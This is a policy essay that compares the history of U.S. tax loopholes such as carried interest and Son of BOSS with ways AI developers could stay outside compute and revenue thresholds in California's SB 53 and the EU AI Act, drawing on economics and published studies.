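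In February 2025, President Trump asked Republicans to end the carried interest tax break. The House tax committee discussed the idea but left it out of its bill. In NOTUS's *Trump Wanted to Close This Wall Street Tax Loophole*, Representative Kevin Hern said members had "a lot of concerns" about the effect on private equity. His colleague Aaron Bean said the committee had also looked at different holding periods, but feared harming "innocent bystanders" on Main Street and in the energy business to reach a few billionaires. CPA Practice Advisor's *Carried Interest Tax Hike Would Barely Dent Federal Debt, Analysis Finds* notes that the final law also left carried interest unchanged.

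Two more bills followed in 2026. In April Senator Ron Wyden introduced the *Ending the Carried Interest Loophole Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which lists thirteen co-sponsors, all Democrats or independents who caucus with them. The bill would require managers to report a calculated amount of compensation each year and pay ordinary income tax on it, even before they received any profits. A matching capital loss would later prevent double taxation. As of May the law had not changed, according to DLA Piper's *Carried interest reform returns to Congress* (2026). In September Senator Elizabeth Warren revived her Stop Wall Street Looting Act, which would also end the tax break, according to Almazora's *Private equity faces challenge from Warren's revived Stop Wall Street Looting Act* (2026).

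### What the break is worth, and what its defenders spend

The Congressional Budget Office's *Tax Carried Interest as Ordinary Income* gives an estimate by Congress's tax staff that taxing carried interest as ordinary income would raise $13.0 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $1.3 billion a year. The Tax Foundation's *Tax Carried Interest at Ordinary Income Tax Rates* estimates a similar $16.3 billion.

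The Budget Lab at Yale estimated the figure at more than $100 billion in 2026. Its researchers used anonymised partnership tax records, according to Axios' *The carried interest taxation debate just changed* (2026), while earlier estimates relied on sources such as the public filings of listed fund managers. Tax records have no line for carried interest, so the researchers counted partners' profits beyond what their contributed capital would explain. This method could include some payments that are not carried interest. The American Investment Council called the analysis "fundamentally flawed" for ignoring how the change would affect investment. Natasha Sarin, the Budget Lab's head, replied that the estimate explicitly accounts for changes in behaviour and may well be too low.

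Wyden's bill would raise more than the option in the budget office's list, presumably because it also ends the delay in paying tax. According to Valdés Viera, an analyst at the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, Yale estimates that the bill would raise $87.7 billion, while the congressional estimate is $63.1 billion. Axios gives the earlier estimate as $47.5 billion.

Disclosed lobbying spending is tiny by comparison. The American Investment Council has spent over $59 million on lobbying since 2007, according to Legis1, or a little over $3 million a year. Accountable.US, a campaign group that opposes the tax break, found that ten trade groups that lobbied around the 2025 tax bill spent nearly $7 million.

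These totals overstate the spending on carried interest because they include lobbying on other issues. The American Investment Council's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter lists carried interest under tax, one of seven subject areas, and the others include health care, banking, trade and antitrust. The totals also understate the spending because they leave out campaign contributions and advertising. The council was also launching a campaign that cost at least $1 million, according to Axios' *Private equity preps a two-part tax fight* (2025).

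Kang found that energy lobbying had an average effect of 0.05 percentage points. Even with an effect that small, lobbying to defend a tax break worth $13 billion over ten years would be worth 0.0005 × $13 billion, or $6.5 million, which is roughly what the ten trade groups spent in total. On Yale's estimate, it would be worth $50 million. Lobbying on carried interest has probably had a larger effect than Kang's average, because at several points the industry needed the support of only a few legislators.

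The official revenue estimate also made it easy for lawmakers to give up on closing the break. Mother Jones observes that lawmakers can forgo a sum that small, even though it is more than the industry is willing to lose. If Yale is right, lawmakers bargained over carried interest for more than a decade using a revenue estimate that was several times too low.

Other industries defend the tax break alongside fund managers. Americans for Financial Reform's *Private Equity Barons Defend Tax Breaks from the Shadows* describes how private equity drew on its ties to oil, gas and property businesses, and how the main association of large apartment landlords led a letter on the subject in March 2025. Property partnerships pay carry too, so the landlords were defending their own interests. Their involvement also let lobbyists talk about housing instead of billionaires, and Bean's remark about innocent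 bystanders suggests the committee found this persuasive.

In *The Curiouser and Curiouser Case of Carried Interests*, McCaffery and Jones reject the usual explanation that a powerful lobby protects the tax break. They call their alternative a "reverse Mancur Olson," in which lawmakers keep proposing to end the break because the threat brings in money from people who want to keep it. This resembles Holcombe's argument about rent extraction. The jump in lobbying after 2006 and the long run of failed bills both fit their explanation. But 57 senators voted for the 2010 package, and it is hard to believe that so many were counting on it to fail. The lobby explanation and the reverse Olson one both predict frequent bills, heavy spending and no repeal, so it is hard to tell from the record which is right.

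### The case for the reduced rate

Defenders of the carried interest treatment deny that it is a loophole. A founder who spends ten years building a company with little money of her own pays the capital gains rate when she sells it, and they say that a fund manager who finds a struggling company, improves it and sells it has done much the same. Carry on a failed investment is worth nothing, and some call the manager's reward for success a return on "sweat equity". The industry argues that if Congress taxed carry like a salary, fewer people would start funds, and pension funds and university endowments would earn less.

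They also appeal to consistency. Partnerships in many industries, from restaurants to oil exploration, reward managers with a share of profits, as the Tax Policy Center's *Goldilocks Meets Private Equity* explains. The term "carried interest" goes back to ship captains who shared in the gains on the cargo they carried. A rule aimed at fund managers would remove them from ordinary partnership law. *There is No Carried Interest Loophole* argues that the current treatment follows the basic principles of the tax system and matches the treatment of similar arrangements in corporations.

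The same paper also claims that the government generally collects more revenue because of carried interest. This can happen, for example, when the other partners are tax-exempt. If the managers in the earlier example took no share and their $10 million went to a pension fund, which pays no tax, the Treasury would collect nothing instead of $2 million. Critics instead compare carried interest with a bonus. If the investors paid the managers the same $10 million that way, the Treasury would collect $3.7 million. Both calculations are correct, but the critics' comparison seems closer to what investors would do, because they would still have to pay somebody to run the fund.

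The argument from risk is weaker than the argument from consistency. A salesperson on commission also risks earning nothing, but pays ordinary tax rates on any commission. Marples grants that the comparison with a business owner may hold for fund companies listed on a stock exchange, but finds that it seems not to hold for income from running a fund. Choi surveyed 167 tax-law professors, and only 10 supported the current treatment.

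Predictions of economic harm vary by source. Swenson (2025), a study hosted by a property trade body, forecasts losses of jobs and tax revenue, and draws partly on an Ernst & Young analysis for the American Investment Council. The Tax Foundation, which is generally sceptical of tax increases, expects the overall economic effects to be small. Weisbach, a Chicago law professor who defended the tax treatment of carried interest in an early and much-cited paper, disclosed that the research began with work funded by the Private Equity Council, as the American Investment Council was then called. Lobbying totals also leave out this kind of spending, though the funding does not make his argument wrong.

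### Retail shelters and the reform of 1986

In the early 1980s a doctor with a high salary could reduce his taxes by investing in a partnership that reported losses. Suppose ten doctors each put $20,000 into a partnership, which borrows another $1.8 million and buys a building for $2 million. The rent exactly covers the interest and running costs. Tax law let owners deduct a building's cost over a number of years as depreciation, whether or not the building was losing value. If the partnership deducts 5% of the cost each year, it reports an annual loss of $100,000, and each doctor deducts $10,000 from a salary taxed at 50%. Each doctor therefore saves $5,000 a year in tax on an investment of $20,000.

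After ten years the partnership sells the building for the same $2 million and repays the loan, and the doctors get their $20,000 back. They have deducted $1 million of the building's cost, so they have a taxable gain of $1 million, or $100,000 each. The top rate on capital gains was 20%, so each pays $20,000 in tax. The deductions had already saved each doctor $50,000, so each is $30,000 better off at the Treasury's expense, although the building has earned nothing.

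The Tax Reform Act of 1986 ended this with the passive-loss rules. Since then, an investor who loses money on rental property, or in a business that someone else runs, has generally been able to deduct the loss only from other passive income. Unused losses carry forward until the investor sells. The doctor's $10,000 no longer reduces the tax on her salary. The rules covered existing partnerships as well as new ones, although Congress phased them in over five years.

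The Act also cut the top tax rate from 50% to 28% and taxed capital gains at the same rate as other income. Even without the passive-loss rules, those two changes would have left the doctors with only the benefit of paying tax later, because ten years of deductions would have saved each of them $28,000 in tax and each would have owed $28,000 in tax on the sale.

The lower rate also compensated people for losing their shelters. A 22-point cut saves $5,500 on every $25,000 of income that used to fall in the top bracket, more than the shelter saved the doctor each year. Many people who lost a shelter were therefore better off overall, as were the much larger number of taxpayers who had never bought one.

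People who owned buildings, or had lent against them, received much less. Buyers were caught in Tullock's transitional gains trap: they had paid prices that included the expected tax savings, so property values fell when the savings disappeared. The firms that put the partnerships together lost their business, and many failed. The change added to the losses of savings banks that had lent heavily on commercial property, though reckless lending and overbuilding also did much damage. Congress had helped create the boom by making depreciation more generous in 1981.

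Property and energy interests won exceptions. The 1986 Act let owners of modest means who help manage their own rentals deduct up to $25,000 of losses, and it exempted many direct investors in oil and gas wells. In 1993 Congress added an exemption for people who work mainly in real estate. It has never restored the shelter for salaried outsiders who invest to get tax losses.

The rest of the reform did not last as well. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares what happened to several broad reforms after Congress passed them, and treats the 1986 Act as largely undone. Congress raised the top rate again within a few years, restored the lower rate on capital gains and kept adding new tax breaks. Airline deregulation, enacted in 1978, lasted much longer. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition, which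 soon made the old system hard to restore. Tax reform did not change the committees that grant tax breaks or the incentives of the people who ask for them. Taxpayers benefited from the lower rates but had no organisation to defend the bargain that produced them.

Patashnik's argument resembles Coate and Morris's argument that firms defend a policy once they have invested in response to it. His argument may also explain why the passive-loss rules lasted longer than the rest of the bargain. Most of the firms that sold loss partnerships had disappeared, and the doctors had put their money elsewhere.

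While the law taxed capital gains and salaries at the same 28%, fund managers gained nothing from having their carried interest treated as capital gains, except possibly a delay in paying tax. Congress separated the rates again in the 1990s for reasons that had little to do with fund managers, and the tax break became valuable again. When a reform closes a loophole without mentioning it, later legislators can reopen it without noticing.

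### Son of BOSS

The shelters of the late 1990s had more exotic designs and richer customers. According to Citizens for Tax Justice, a research group that favours higher taxes on companies, the large accounting firms were also lobbying more on tax then and had a reputation for winning tax breaks for their corporate clients.

One of the best-known tax shelters was Son of BOSS, a successor to a scheme called the "bond and option sales strategy". Suppose someone has just sold a business and owes tax on a gain of $20 million. She buys financial options for $20 million and at the same time sells almost identical options for $19.8 million, so her net cost is $200,000. She then transfers both sets of options to a partnership. For tax purposes, she counts the $20 million she paid as the cost of her share in the partnership but ignores her obligation under the options she sold, on the theory that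 it might never fall due. When she disposes of the share for about $200,000, she reports a loss of $19.8 million. At a 20% rate, this saves her almost $4 million in tax, from which she pays the promoters' fees.

The IRS could attack the scheme under existing law. American courts had long refused to recognise transactions with no real purpose or effect apart from saving tax, a principle known as the economic substance doctrine. The IRS issued a notice against the original BOSS shelter in December 1999 and another against its successor in August 2000. The second notice warned that the losses were not allowable and put the scheme on a list of transactions that buyers had to report. Promoters had to register it and keep lists of their customers, which investigators then sought. In 2004 the IRS offered buyers a settlement under which they gave up the whole claimed loss and in most cases paid a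 penalty, and within a year it had collected more than $3 billion.

Disclosure rules had existed before, but the penalties were too low to deter violations. Senate investigators published a 1998 memo in which a partner at the accounting firm KPMG compared the average fee from one shelter, $360,000, with a maximum penalty of $31,000 for not registering it. The threat of prosecution later led to a much larger penalty. In August 2005 KPMG admitted to fraud in selling several shelters, including a version of Son of BOSS, and agreed to pay $456 million. In return the government postponed the criminal case against the firm, and it later dropped the case.

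The market for the shelter disappeared even though enforcement sometimes failed. A judge threw out charges against thirteen former KPMG employees because the government had pressed the firm to stop paying their legal fees. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled, in *United States v. Home Concrete & Supply*, that the IRS had only three years, not six, to challenge this kind of overstated cost, which let some buyers keep their tax savings.

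Congress did not write the economic substance doctrine into the tax code until March 2010, after similar proposals had failed repeatedly during the previous decade. The provision passed as a small part of the financing for President Obama's health-care reform, long after the IRS had dealt with Son of BOSS. A transaction to which the doctrine applies must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. If the transaction fails either test, the taxpayer owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if she did not disclose the relevant facts.

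### Why only one of them survived

Legitimacy explains part of the difference. A senator can defend carried interest in a public hearing, with a respectable theory about partnerships and a law professor to support it. Nobody could defend Son of BOSS that way, because the buyer claimed a $19.8 million loss she had never suffered. But a decent legal argument is not enough to save a tax break. The doctors' partnerships were legal, and Congress had deliberately made them more attractive five years before it ended them.

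Publicity did not end the carried interest tax break either. It is one of the most notorious provisions in American tax law, and 77% of respondents in a 2019 poll wanted to end policies that let private equity executives avoid their share of tax. Disclosure did work against Son of BOSS, but there it gave the IRS the names of people who owed money. Better data on carried interest would still help reformers, who for years had to argue over a break whose size nobody could measure well.

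The outcome depended heavily on whether the IRS or Congress had to act. The IRS issued its notice against Son of BOSS within about a year of its first warning on the family of shelters, while Congress took a decade to pass a statute on the same kind of abuse. Influence in Congress was of limited use to the promoters because they would have needed a new law to save the shelter, whereas defenders of carried interest only have to block one. Mother Jones notes that the IRS created the carried interest break through its own rules and could in theory reverse it the same way, but presidents have left the matter to Congress. A reversal would also be harder to defend in court now, because the three-year rule of 2017 is based on the assumption that carry on assets held for longer is a capital gain.

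AI laws also differ in who can change their scope. Only the legislature can change California's definition of a frontier model, so a company that benefits from it is in roughly the same position as a fund manager who benefits from carried interest. A company below the EU threshold would have to challenge a decision by the Commission, which can change the threshold alone.

Putting reforms into large packages helped to close some gaps but failed with carried interest, which reformers included in packages in 2010, 2021 and 2022. The difference seems to lie in how easily negotiators could remove a measure. The drafters of the 1986 Act had promised to keep total revenue unchanged, so for every shelter they spared, they had to find money for the rate cuts elsewhere. In 2022 Schumer needed one more vote, so he gave up the carried interest measure and used a replacement that raised far more money.

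## Compute and revenue thresholds

A company can benefit from a numerical threshold by deliberately keeping its model or revenue below it, or by carrying on as before while better technology makes the threshold matter less. The second requires no decision from anyone, and so far it seems to explain more of what has happened under AI laws.

### When it pays to stop at the line

A threshold of this kind creates a notch, a point at which a small increase in size brings a sudden jump in cost or duty. Let T be the threshold, C the amount of training computation a developer would choose if there were no law, and K the cost of the duties that begin at T. If π(C) is the profit from a model trained with C operations, the developer stops at T when

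π(C) − π(T) < K

That is, it stops when the extra profit from the larger model is less than the cost of complying, K. This includes paperwork, legal fees, the cost of any launch delay and expected penalties.

A developer whose planned training run is just over the threshold will often meet this condition, because the last few per cent of the run add little profit. Suppose computing costs $140 million per 10^26 operations, each doubling of computation adds the same amount to a model's revenue, and the developer plans the most profitable run. If that run is c times the threshold of 10^26 operations, stopping at the threshold reduces the developer's profit by 140 × (c ln c − c + 1) million dollars.

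| Ideal training run | Profit lost by stopping at 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $0.7 million |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $2.6 million |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $15 million |
| 2 × 10^26 | $54 million |

If K is $2 million, only developers whose ideal training run is up to about 1.17 × 10^26 operations stop at the threshold. If K is $50 million, perhaps because the duties would delay a launch by weeks, developers with ideal runs of up to almost 2 × 10^26 do too. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever profit is fairly flat around its peak.

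Under California's SB 53, a company bears much of the cost of compliance only once. When it first becomes a large frontier developer, it has to write and publish a safety framework and start sending the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. For each later model, it has to produce a risk assessment and a transparency report, which can be part of an ordinary model card. A company that has already trained one model with more than 10^26 operations therefore has little reason to keep the next one below that threshold. A newcomer has more reason to stay below it, but if its revenue is under $500 million, it only has to publish a short transparency report and report incidents.

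The EU's notch is probably steeper. The duties for models with systemic risk begin at 10^25 operations regardless of the company's revenue, and a run of that size costs about a tenth as much. In the same invented example, a K of $2 million would hold back developers with ideal runs of up to 1.58 × 10^25 operations.

### Getting more capability under the line

A developer can improve its model while staying below a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this. The paper predates SB 53's passage and compares each method with President Biden's executive order, the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

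Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tune it with another 4 × 10^25. If a rule counts only the original run, the model stays below a threshold of 10^26 even though its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much computation as the original run, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the point at which it amounts to retraining. A published scaling law, a formula that relates training computation to performance, implies that 14.4% more computation cuts a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. They would therefore count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original computation.

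SB 53 is stricter and counts all of it, along with reinforcement learning. On a plain reading, though, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation on the model to meet the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. A court might reject this reading if the two companies had planned the split.

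Reusing existing models can save more. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an older and usually larger one. Kickstarting and reincarnation are similar methods for reinforcement learning, in which a new agent learns partly from an existing agent. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training computation by up to about ten times. One kickstarted agent, for example, matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Tenfold looks like an upper limit, though. Some of their other evidence concerns the size of the new model rather than the computation used to train it, and in their most direct comparison of training computation, the best distilled models needed 60% less than models trained without distillation, a 2.5-fold reduction.

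A developer could also train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a distilled "student" below the threshold. Under SB 53, training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it must send the state summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally. But the student is a new model, and the Act's definition of a frontier model mentions neither distillation nor the teacher's computation, so the company could presumably release the student without a transparency report.

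In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the enlarged version, which learns faster than a new model of the same size. Estimated reductions in training compute range from 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts both stages of training because it includes "other material modifications" to an earlier model. But an expanded model that needed only 5 × 10^25 operations in total is not covered, even if it matches a model trained from scratch with 10^26.

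Inference is the computation a finished model uses to answer a request. A developer can increase it by having the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference per request can make up for about 100 times less training. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

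*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act, the Biden order and Britain's emerging code of practice attach no duty to inference, and calls this the loophole "least addressed in the law". SB 53 does not count inference either. But relying on inference to avoid a law is expensive, because an answer that used to cost a cent to produce would cost between $1 and $10, and the developer would pay that on every request.

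| Method | Estimated saving in training computation | Does SB 53's count close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | None, but some rules may leave it out of the total | Yes, within one company |
| Model reuse | Up to about 10 times | No |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Only if the stages add up to more than 10^26 |
| More inference | About 100 times | No |

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind these figures were not designed to measure savings. They also give no example of a developer using any of the methods to avoid a law. A company that uses one benefits from the gap whatever its motive, but developers already use all four to save money or improve products, so a regulator would find it very hard to prove that a company had chosen one to avoid a law.

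### How a fixed number drifts

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of performance that once took 10^26 operations takes, after t years,

10^26 / 6^t

After three years, the requirement would be 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Matching a training run that cost $140 million would then cost about $650,000 at the same price per operation. The requirement would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. The sixfold annual rate is an uncertain average and may not hold for every ability, but even at threefold a year, the requirement after three years would be 3.7 × 10^24, which is still below both thresholds.

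Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that the law's coverage could instead grow, as cheaper computing and continued investment push more models over the threshold and bring in more developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used for frontier models doubles about every six months. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10^26. Ten months later, outside analysts counted a few models above 10^26.

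A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As computing gets cheaper, companies can train unremarkable models with more than 10^26 operations, while companies with better algorithms can train excellent ones with less.

Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 is the best evidence so far that the threshold has become too narrow. In it, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he also thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single run, even if it doesn't limit its own research. He still thinks computation is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments and for producing training data. But a company can spend heavily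 on experiments without bringing any one model closer to the threshold.

### What the disclosure means for coverage

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under SB 53. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a model using more than 10^26 operations, so one such model is enough, and a company keeps the status even if its later models are smaller. In a reply to backslashN's post, forum member Vladimir Nesov named Mythos and Fable as Claude models that may have exceeded the threshold.

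Most of a frontier developer's duties apply only to its models above the compute threshold. A company that releases one model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and four trained with 6 × 10^25 has to report only on the first.

The legislature chose to exclude models below the compute threshold, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying only on a threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs had already left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

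Unreleased models may be a larger problem. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. The disclosure about 10^26 concerned released models, so nobody outside the company knows whether these three reached that threshold. If the November model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic would not have to mention it in the summaries of internal risk it sends to California.

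A gap that is worth little to Anthropic would be worth more to a developer that had something embarrassing to report or wanted to keep a powerful internal model secret.

### The $500 million line

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

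Few companies would hold down their revenue to stay below the $500 million threshold. If the heavier duties cost $2 million a year and a company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would give up at most $5 million in sales to avoid them. Only a company expecting revenue between $500 million and $505 million would therefore consider it, and AI companies that double their sales every year will rarely land in that range. A company also can't get under the threshold by splitting in two, because the Act counts the combined revenue of all businesses under common control.

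The delay before the heavier duties apply is more valuable to developers. The Act's threshold is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a developer that earned $50 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 would not have those duties until January 2027. By then it might have released several frontier models.

A laboratory funded by investors can wait much longer. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised money in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion with no product to sell. It is not publicly known whether the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. If it did so before earning much revenue, it would not have to publish a safety framework. It would not have to publish a transparency report either until it released the model to someone outside the company.

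Inflation slowly makes the revenue threshold stricter, because the Act does not adjust it for rising prices. At 3% inflation, $500 million in ten years will buy what $372 million buys today. But the heavier duties apply only to companies that cross both the revenue and compute thresholds, so a company whose models all stay below 10^26 avoids them however high its revenue is.

### French firms at 50 employees

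France has had a notch at 50 employees for long enough that economists can measure its effects. A firm that reached this size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a more demanding procedure for mass dismissals. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many with 49 employees as with 50. Economists call this excess of firms just below a notch "bunching".

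They estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost somewhat less. Small firms gained because the duties made larger firms hire fewer people, which held down the wages that small firms had to pay.

Small French firms therefore had reason to like the threshold, which exempted them and burdened their larger rivals. They would have lost if the government had either extended the duties to everyone or abolished them. AI start-ups may be in a similar position when they compete with large laboratories for customers, though SB 53's duties are too light to affect prices or wages much.

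Some of the French bunching may reflect under-reporting. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found a much weaker spike in payroll records than in the headcounts that firms reported themselves. Many firms that reported 49 employees seem to have had more. Governments also rely on developers' own figures for training computation, and Ansari's paper on hardware points out that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent way to check them. A steep notch in an AI law could lead developers to evade it by reporting false figures, as well as to build smaller models.

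France has since softened its notch. Many of the duties now begin only after a firm has had 50 or more employees for five consecutive calendar years, which removes much of the reason to avoid hiring a fiftieth employee. A similar grace period in an AI law would exempt several generations of models.

### American banks at $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just below that threshold for several years. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the threshold to $250 billion and argued that banks like his posed no systemic risk. His bank then had about $40 billion in assets and was growing, so it would soon have crossed the $50 billion threshold.

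Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the 2010 law is named after, agreed with Becker that $50 billion was too low, although by then he had joined the board of Signature Bank, another growing bank below the threshold. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to regulate banks above $100 billion. The Fed chose fairly light rules for most of them.

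Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve’s Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Because of transition periods, the bank was also not due to face the Fed's stress test until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion in assets.

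The higher threshold was probably not the main cause of the failure. The review put much of the blame on the bank's managers, and on supervisors who noticed problems but acted slowly. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next, and no ordinary liquidity rule would have covered withdrawals that large. The earlier rules might still have helped by forcing the managers to deal with the shortage months before the run. Within days of the failure, Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to restore the $50 billion threshold, but it never came to a vote.

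The bank's history suggests that firms expecting to cross a threshold soon will care most about it, because they have the most to gain from a change. A giant bank will be above any plausible threshold and a village bank will be below it, so neither gains much if it moves. In AI, this points to developers with perhaps $200 million to $500 million in revenue and models trained with close to 10^26 operations. Legislators are also most reluctant to burden these firms.

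### Have AI models bunched?

No published study appears to have shown bunching among AI models. It would be hard to detect at present because developers usually keep their training computation secret and outside estimates can be badly wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure he reworked his estimate on the assumption that they had used a quarter as much. In the earlier example with a K of $2 million, only models within 17% of the threshold shrink, so a fourfold error would hide them completely. The French study also covered a whole country's firms, while only a few AI models have come near 10^26 operations.

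Anthropic's disclosures are some evidence against bunching. If the company had limited its training compute to avoid the law, its models would probably sit just below 10^26 operations, but McCandlish said that many took considerably less. Better algorithms are a more likely explanation for that than legal caution. Bunching is more likely at the EU's threshold, because more models are near it and the duties are heavier.

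### The case for thresholds

Because developers can work out their training computation in advance, the EU can require them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A regulator that doubts a developer's figure can look for evidence of the many chips and large amount of electricity that a large training run needs, and cloud companies already keep billing records of the chips each customer uses. Ansari's hardware paper cites classifiers that identified AI training on computing clusters with 95% accuracy, though nobody has tested them systematically against developers trying to hide their training.

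A threshold also saves regulators and small firms a lot of work. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, too many to test each one for dangerous abilities, but fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Anyone who can pay for a run of 10^26 operations can afford to write a report about it, whereas the same report might take a university laboratory weeks.

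The alternatives also have gaps. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories limit themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures show that such a limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3, because o3 gained so much from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index and o3 scored 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. A legal trigger based on tests of dangerous abilities would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but developers could not know in advance whether the law applied.

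For these reasons, Ansari's paper on inference concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for a first screening if lawmakers do not rely on them alone. The right number is more disputed. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Anthropic has favoured an American threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, but the investor David Sacks objects that a draft federal bill with that number would eventually cover start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of improvement.

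## Definitions of models, developers and high-risk uses

A regulator can use some physical evidence to check whether a model meets a compute threshold. Many AI rules depend instead on terms such as "new model", "provider" or "substantially assist", and the company that has to comply is usually the first to decide whether they apply to it. The company may decide honestly, but it knows which answer is cheaper, and the regulator may never see its reasoning.

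Suppose complying with a rule costs a company K. If the company declares its product outside the rule, it pays nothing unless the regulator examines the product, disagrees and imposes a fine F, which happens with probability p. Declaring the product outside is cheaper on average when

p × F < K

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that making an AI system comply with the EU AI Act can cost as much as €400,000. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million, or more for very large companies. At those figures, a company that wrongly classifies its system as not high-risk saves money on average if its chance of being fined is below about 2.7%. Both figures are upper limits, and a company whose classification is rejected still has to comply afterwards. But whatever the figures are, a vague definition helps the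 company because it makes a wrong classification harder to prove and easier to excuse as an honest mistake.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and her co-authors use "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves money. They sort possible avoision strategies by how much of the AI Act a company would escape.

| Target | Possible strategy under the AI Act | Precedent |
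|---|---|---|
| Scope: escape the whole law | Put a human reviewer or a simple rule-based program between the AI and the final decision | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
| Exemptions: escape all or some duties | Label commercial work as research, or release an "open-source" model that few others can afford to run | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
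| Categories: face lighter duties | Sell a product for schools as a general-purpose model, or define its intended uses so narrowly that a customer becomes the provider | Ford imported cargo vans as passenger vehicles |

Ford fitted vans with rear seats before shipping them to the United States, paid the 2.5% tariff on passenger vehicles instead of the 25% tariff on cargo vans, and then removed the seats. (Yew and colleagues attribute this tactic to Chrysler.) An appeals court ruled in 2019 that the vans counted as cargo vans, and Ford agreed to pay $365 million in 2024. Courts can therefore close such a loophole by considering what a product is actually for, although in this case it took more than a decade.

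The AI strategies are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies using them, and no court had interpreted the Act when they wrote. Some of the strategies are hard to tell from good practice. A human reviewer can be a safeguard, but people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may take a system outside the law's scope without making it safer.

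### When does a changed model become a new one?

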